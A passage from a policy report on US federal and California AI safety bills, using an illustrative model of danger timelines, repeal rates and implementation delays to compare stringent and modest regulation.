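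The burden of proof matters just as much. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required the Commerce Secretary to justify an emergency order if a developer challenged it. That may be fair for a temporary order against a single model, but it would be a poor basis for routine regulation, especially if the company held the evidence. A disclosure law is a better step toward stronger rules if it gives regulators access to the information they would need to meet a higher burden of proof later.

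After a law passes, how it is used becomes the better guide to whether it will block stronger rules. Nebhnani's *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?* argues that disclosure becomes a ceiling when it changes neither people's behaviour nor what regulators do, and a beginning when officials examine the reports, order further tests and punish serious failures. Nebhnani notes concerns that California's agencies may lack the technical staff for this work. One early indication will be how the attorney general responds to the complaint that OpenAI released its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised.

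When the FRONTIER Act was introduced in July, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, called it "only the first step" (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The nudge experiments suggest that describing a measure this way helps preserve support for stronger ones. But politicians and companies can promise further steps without taking them. California's December bills will give both a chance to show whether they meant it. Developers that endorsed disclosure and audits will have to decide whether to support, oppose or try to weaken rules that could limit what they build.

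## How timelines change the calculation

Suppose Congress passes an AI licensing law in 2027 and repeals it in 2029. The law could prevent a disaster if the first AI system capable of causing a catastrophe appears in 2028, but it will have done almost nothing if that system appears in 2040. A disclosure law that lasts for decades would protect people less in 2028, but it would still be in force in 2040. Two advocates can therefore agree about how long each law would last and still want different bills, because they expect dangerous AI at different times.

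### Danger against repeal

Adding up years of reduced risk, as in the earlier comparison of a licensing law with a disclosure law, works only if the yearly risk is small. If a catastrophe could come next year, most of the disclosure law's twenty years may come too late to matter. The model below, which is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers, accounts for this.

Danger arrives at a rate of L per year, so the average wait is one year if L is 1 and ten years if L is 0.1. A rule that is in force when danger arrives cuts the harm by a share s. Opponents repeal the rule at a rate of r per year, so it lasts 1/r years on average.

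The rule helps only if danger comes before repeal. When two events could each happen first, and both have constant rates, each one's chance of coming first is its share of the combined rate. The chance that danger comes before repeal is therefore L / (L + r), and the value of the rule is:

V = s × L / (L + r)

A value of 0.40 means that the rule removes 40 percent of the expected harm.

A stringent rule might cut harm by 60 percent but last only two years on average (s = 0.6, r = 0.5), while a modest rule might cut it by 20 percent and last twenty (s = 0.2, r = 0.05). If danger is one year away on average, the stringent rule is worth 0.40 and the modest rule 0.19. If danger is ten years away on average, the modest rule is better, at 0.13 to the stringent rule's 0.10. The two are equal when danger is a little under six years away on average.

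The flip depends on assuming that opponents repeal the stringent rule ten times as often as the modest one, and the studies of repeal do not show that strictness has so large an effect. Because the stringent rule cuts harm by three times as much in this example, it is better on every timeline unless it is repealed more than three times as often. With a repeal rate of 0.15, it would be worth 0.24 even if danger were ten years away. Anyone who doubts that strict laws are especially fragile should prefer them on any timeline, provided that the strict bill can pass and would take effect on time.

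### Late starts and later upgrades

Stringent laws often start late because a regulator must first hire staff and write standards. Suppose the stringent rule begins 18 months after it passes, and ignore the chance of repeal during the wait. The rule is useless if danger arrives before it begins, and the chance that danger does not arrive by then is e^(−1.5L). At L = 1 that chance is 22 percent, so the rule's value falls from 0.40 to 0.09, less than half the value of a modest rule that starts at once.

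With these numbers, the delayed rule is worse than the modest one on every timeline, because near danger probably comes before the rule starts and distant danger probably comes after its repeal. At L = 1, the stringent rule loses its advantage if it starts more than nine months late.

A modest rule may also lead to a stronger one. Suppose legislators upgrade it at a rate of 0.2 per year, or after five years on average, to a stringent rule that has gained defenders and lasts ten years (s = 0.6, r = 0.1). The upgraded rule is worth U = 0.6 × L / (L + 0.1). Danger, repeal or the upgrade could now come first, so the modest rule's value becomes:

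V = (0.2 × L + 0.2 × U) / (L + 0.05 + 0.2)

| Rule | Danger expected in one year (L = 1) | Danger expected in ten years (L = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stringent, starts at once | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Stringent, starts after 18 months | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Modest, never upgraded | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Modest, with a ratchet | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The ratchet helps much more when danger is far away. The chance that the upgrade comes before danger or repeal is 57 percent at L = 0.1 but only 16 percent at L = 1. Even if upgrades took two years on average, roughly California's pace if it strengthens SB 53 in 2027, the modest rule would be worth only about 0.30 at L = 1.

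The value of the information that disclosure laws produce also depends on timelines. Ziosi and others describe an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators who act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait leave people exposed. SB 53's disclosures could ease the dilemma, but the first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, and legislators would then need time to act on it. Someone who expects danger within a year should put little value on evidence that will arrive so late.

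So far the model has assumed that both bills pass. If a bill might fail, its value has to be multiplied by its chance of passing. At L = 1, a stringent bill that starts at once breaks even with a modest bill that has a ratchet if its chance of passing is about 62 percent of the modest bill's (0.25 / 0.40). If the modest bill has a 50 percent chance, the stringent bill needs about 31 percent. At L = 0.1, the stringent bill would have to be more than twice as likely to pass as the modest one to break even, which is hard to imagine for two versions of the same law.

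If the modest rule is locked in, its upgrade rate is zero and it returns to 0.19 and 0.13. At L = 1, the stringent bill then breaks even if its chance of passing is about 48 percent of the modest bill's. Hashim raises this concern in warning that Anthropic's draft federal bill could end the opportunity for stronger regulation.

A modest law that locks in can be worse than no law. Suppose that without it, legislators would pass the well-defended stringent rule after five years on average. At L = 0.1, having no law would be worth 0.20, more than the 0.13 from the locked-in law. At L = 1, having no law would be worth only 0.09, so the modest law would be better. Lock-in is therefore mainly a worry for people with long timelines. But a ban on stronger state laws is more harmful when danger is near. The three-year bar that Roll Call reported in the Great American AI Act would have had a 95 percent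 chance of being in force when danger arrived at L = 1, and 26 percent at L = 0.1.

### What the model leaves out

The model holds L constant whatever the law requires, and this is its largest omission. A cap on how fast AI capabilities grow would lower L, giving researchers more time to make systems safe and legislators more time to pass other laws. Because the model leaves out these benefits, it undervalues rules that limit the pace of development.

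The model also assumes that repeal is equally likely at any moment. A rate of 0.5 implies a 39 percent chance of repeal in the first year, but Congress rarely repeals a major law before another election. A strict federal law signed in 2027 would face a Democratic Congress until January 2029. The model therefore probably makes strict rules look worse than they are on short timelines, although officials can still decline to apply a law that Congress has not repealed.

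Danger is also a single event in the model, whereas real AI incidents vary in size. Some serve as warnings. The Hugging Face hack, for example, made strict bills easier to propose. If smaller incidents are likely before a catastrophe, the upgrade rate will rise as danger gets closer, which strengthens the case for the modest rule.

The shares of harm prevented are also guesses. An advocate who thinks disclosure cuts harm by 5 percent, not 20, will find the stringent rule better on both timelines. One who expects a new regulator to do its job badly might put the stringent rule's share at 30 percent instead of 60. The two rules would then be worth almost the same at L = 1, and the modest rule would be much better at L = 0.1.

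Finally, the model treats the two bills as alternatives, although advocates can often support both.

### Holding out for a better legislature

Political scientists have a more developed model of a similar choice. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017) studied how far a politician should push policy today if an election might change who holds power. In each of two periods, a proposer offers a policy and a veto player, such as the legislator whose vote decides whether a bill passes, accepts or rejects it. The policy in force after the first period stays in force in the second unless both sides agree to change it.

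An invented example shows how this works. Put the strictness of AI law on a scale where 0 is the law today. The deciding senator would like a 3 but will accept anything up to 6, because 6 is no further from 3 than 0 is. An advocate who controls the agenda can therefore get a 6. What happens next depends on the election:

- A friendlier senator, who wants a 5, takes the deciding seat. If the law is already at 6, this senator will not make it any stricter. If there is still no law, the same senator will accept anything up to 10. The advocate would have got a stricter law by waiting.
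- Opponents take over the agenda, and the deciding senator wants a 1. If the law is at 6, this senator will accept anything down to −4, which might mean a federal law that removes existing state protections. If there is still no law, the senator will block any attempt to go below 0. A strict law can therefore lead to a reversal that leaves people worse off than before it passed.
- The new proposer and the deciding senator want to move the law in opposite directions. Nothing changes, so the advocate should have pushed for as much as possible before the election.

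Buisseret and Bernhardt conclude that moderate policies are not "inherently more robust to changes in political power". In their model, a policy lasts when the people who later hold power cannot agree on a replacement. This challenges the assumption that a law will survive because it is modest. However, the model does not include auditors, officials or companies whose interests change once a law is in force.

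In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, timelines affect how much weight the proposer gives to the second period. They prove that a proposer who cares more about the future always holds back more today. They designed the model for elections, but the same reasoning applies to AI: someone who thinks it could cause a disaster before the next election has little reason to hold back. When danger is near, both this model and the simple one above favour a stricter law now, for different reasons.

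Even a patient proposer needs a good chance of keeping power to justify waiting. When a reform-minded veto player becomes more likely, the proposer asks for less today only if the chance of controlling the agenda again is above a threshold, which always lies between 50 and 75 percent under the paper's main assumptions. Below that threshold, the proposer does better by asking for more now.

If opponents of reform expect reformers to win the next election and care enough about the future, they may propose more reform than the reformers would, because a mild law now can head off a drastic one later. Some historians explain Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867 this way. A Conservative government extended the vote to part of the working class, and by one account this postponed further reform for nearly twenty years. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin reported a worry among Democrats that Republicans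 would try to pass their own AI bill before the new Congress took over. This does not prove that Republicans had such a plan, but the model explains why they might have wanted one.

Gridlock is the case closest to American politics in 2027 and 2028. Democrats will control what comes to a vote, while Senate Republicans and President Trump can block it. A federal AI law that got past them would be hard to repeal before January 2029. This favours asking for the strictest law that enough Republicans will accept. An advocate could instead wait for a fully Democratic government in 2029, but danger might arrive first. In the simple model, the chance of that during a two-year wait is 86 percent at L = 1 and 18 percent at L = 0.1.

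### How soon people expect danger

Forecasts differ by decades. In November 2026, Hashim and colleagues wrote that AI companies could reach recursive self-improvement as soon as the summer of 2027, "depending on who you ask". Reports that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI had increased fears of this. In the same article, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current trajectory.

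Other researchers have expected a much longer wait. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The survey came before most of the progress that now worries Christiano, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would say today. But the date given a 50 percent chance was already 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey, which suggests that such estimates are unstable and vary widely.

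These forecasts also concern different things. Companies might build a superintelligence safely, and a much less capable system might help someone make a biological weapon. Each forecast gives only a rough value for L.

Christiano's one-third chance within a year corresponds to an L of about 0.4, or an expected wait of two and a half years. At that rate, a stringent rule that starts at once and a modest rule with a ratchet are each worth 0.27, while a modest rule without a ratchet is worth 0.18. So even under a forecast that most people would find alarming, the choice depends on whether weak laws lead to stronger ones, and the evidence for that is mixed. A 50 percent chance by 2047 corresponds to an L of about 0.03. At this lower rate, even a modest rule without a ratchet is worth about twice as much as the stringent one.

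Most people are unsure which forecast to believe, so they should average each rule's value across the forecasts instead of picking the most likely one. Suppose someone thinks danger is either one year or ten years away on average. If the modest rule has no ratchet, the stringent rule is better once the one-year case has a 14 percent probability. With a ratchet, that threshold rises to about 46 percent. An advocate can therefore favour the stringent rule while believing that danger is probably a decade away.

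Mowshowitz has changed his position in the way the model predicts. He endorsed SB 27, the California bill that could cap how fast AI capabilities grow, because self-improving AI "could well be less than a year away". He would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, when he would have worried more that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He still sees that risk but now thinks people have to accept it.

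### The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three main federal bills, but Hashim and colleagues say most of its measures would take 18 months to start. They call this delay the bill's biggest problem, although they note that the Commerce Secretary could order companies to halt dangerous models almost immediately.

In the model, the law's value depends heavily on the emergency power. Without it, a stringent rule with an 18-month delay is worth 0.09 at L = 1. If emergency orders alone cut the harm during the wait by 13 percent, the law would be worth as much as a modest rule that started at once and had no ratchet. At L = 0.1, the orders would have to cut that harm by 34 percent, because most of the danger would come after the wait.

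Whether emergency orders could do this much depends on what officials know. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would probably not yet be working inside the companies, so the Secretary would have to rely on voluntary tests, news reports and whatever developers disclose under other laws. California's reports could help if the state shared them. The Secretary would also have to be willing to act, which is never certain with a reserve power.

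The delay also creates a political problem. If President Trump signed the bill on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 January 2029, days before a new Congress and a new president took office. Opponents could try to repeal the standards before companies had spent much on meeting them and before evaluators had found faults that the public could see. That date should worry even advocates who don't expect dangerous AI until the 2030s.

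Advocates with short timelines should focus on shortening the delay, even if that makes the rule somewhat less durable. At L = 1, cutting the delay from 18 months to six raises the value of the stringent rule from 0.09 to 0.24, while halving the repeal rate raises it only to 0.11. But at L = 0.1, halving the repeal rate adds about seven times as much value as the shorter delay.

A faster start has drawbacks, however. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI because the technical standards were not ready, and an American regulator that began before it had enough staff might also ask for a delay. Congress could instead require companies to report incidents and admit government evaluators within a few months, and apply binding standards later, once officials had written them.

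### An opening in Congress

*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". The elections then gave Congress another chance to act. According to Lau and colleagues, an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This gives the new Democratic majorities a reason to pass legislation, but the question combined safety with complaints about data centres, so the result does not show that voters want licensing.

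Democrats have not agreed on who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. In November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against such a committee to protect their authority over AI. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not given a view. Disputes like these can take months, and at L = 1 each month of delay reduces a bill's value by about 8 percent.

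They also disagree about content. Maria Cantwell, who will probably lead the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking for comments in November. In the statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Don Beyer said it was vital to tackle AI safety swiftly and to "get it right". Those aims conflict if danger is close. Every version would still need Republican votes, and winning them could take longer than drafting.

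Modest federal bills face most of the same delays as stringent ones. In the model, the modest rule starts at once. That is true of California's SB 53, which is already in force, but not of any federal disclosure bill. In Congress, the fair comparison is between a stringent bill and a modest bill that both still have to pass, and the stringent bill looks better in that comparison than it does against an existing law.

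### The state route

Hashim and colleagues argue that states offer the best chance of fast and decisive action. The federal executive branch can move even faster, as it did against Anthropic in June, but they consider it too capricious to rely on. They thought California could pass limits on self-improving AI early in 2027, because Governor-elect Becerra had promised to work with the legislature from January.

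California has moved quickly so far, with legislators introducing bills of varying strictness in December, 80 days after Newsom's executive order. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by placing evaluators inside companies, treating self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lowering the computing threshold to a tenth of its present level. SB 27 would add limits on the pace of research, including a delay before developers could use a new model for AI research. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, which KTVU describes as temporary. The state attorney general is sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, and Mowshowitz endorses both, so supporters do not yet have to choose between the milder bill and the stricter one.

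After a California bill passes, it usually doesn't take effect until the following January, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). A bill introduced in December 2026 and signed during 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, almost thirteen months after its introduction. At L = 1, the chance that danger has not arrived by then is about 34 percent. If the law took effect four months after its introduction, the chance would be about 72 percent.

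Legislators can avoid the wait by adding an urgency clause, which makes a law take effect as soon as the governor signs it but requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats went into the November elections with three-quarters of the seats, so they could pass one without Republicans if few of their own members defected. Moses also mentions the state budget process, executive orders and emergency powers as faster routes. Advocates with short timelines might do well to accept a weaker bill to win the extra votes an urgency clause needs.

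The two audit laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 show how slowly ordinary legislation can take effect. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set criteria for the independent organisations that SB 813 lets it certify, and AB 1405's registry of AI auditors does not start until 2029. This schedule is reasonable for building an auditing profession over ten years, but it offers almost no protection to someone who expects danger within one year.

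Other states could follow. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there.

The main weakness of the state route is that opponents can stop a law in court before it takes effect. The Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws, and a judge paused Colorado's AI Act within days of the department joining a lawsuit against it. A year-long court order would do little harm if danger were a decade away, but it could remove most of the value of an emergency shutdown law if danger were close. Strict limits on research would probably attract a lawsuit sooner than stronger reporting duties.

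### Is legislation already too slow?

Some people who expect self-improving AI within months have given up on legislation because they think it is too slow. Congress has spent years debating AI without passing a safety law for frontier models, the strongest bill would take another 18 months to start, and new regulators need time to learn the work. On this view, if AI begins to improve itself next summer, a law that takes effect in 2028 will be too late, and advocates could have spent their time persuading the companies to slow down.

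Hashim and colleagues call this premature. They accept that federal legislation looks unlikely if only a few months are left, but say the odds are "far from zero". They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks people underestimate how quickly Congress can act. Piper warns that anyone who gives up on laws and treaties has to rely on AI companies to slow themselves down, which she considers a terrible plan.

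Congress has moved quickly in emergencies. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in March 2020 Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency over the coronavirus. But both laws followed disasters that everyone could see, and both relied largely on agencies that already existed. A law that gives an existing official the power to halt a model could work almost as quickly, but a licensing system would take much longer because it would need new standards and hundreds of new staff.

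The alternative is not obviously faster. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own because it did not want to stop while less careful companies continued. Hashim and colleagues quote a New York Times article in which some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its rivals carried on. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the suggestion. A law could bind all the companies in its jurisdiction at once, which would remove part of the objection to pausing alone, but not the worry about developers abroad.

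Christiano's one-third chance of superintelligence within a year leaves a two-thirds chance that it takes longer, and a law that took effect in a year would then still be in time. Advocates can also make the most difference in that case, because nothing they do now can speed up a law that would otherwise come too late. People who give up on legislation overlook this possibility. Giving up makes sense only for someone nearly certain that danger will arrive before any law could take effect. Even then, an emergency shutdown power with an urgency clause would be worth trying in California, where legislators could vote on it within months.
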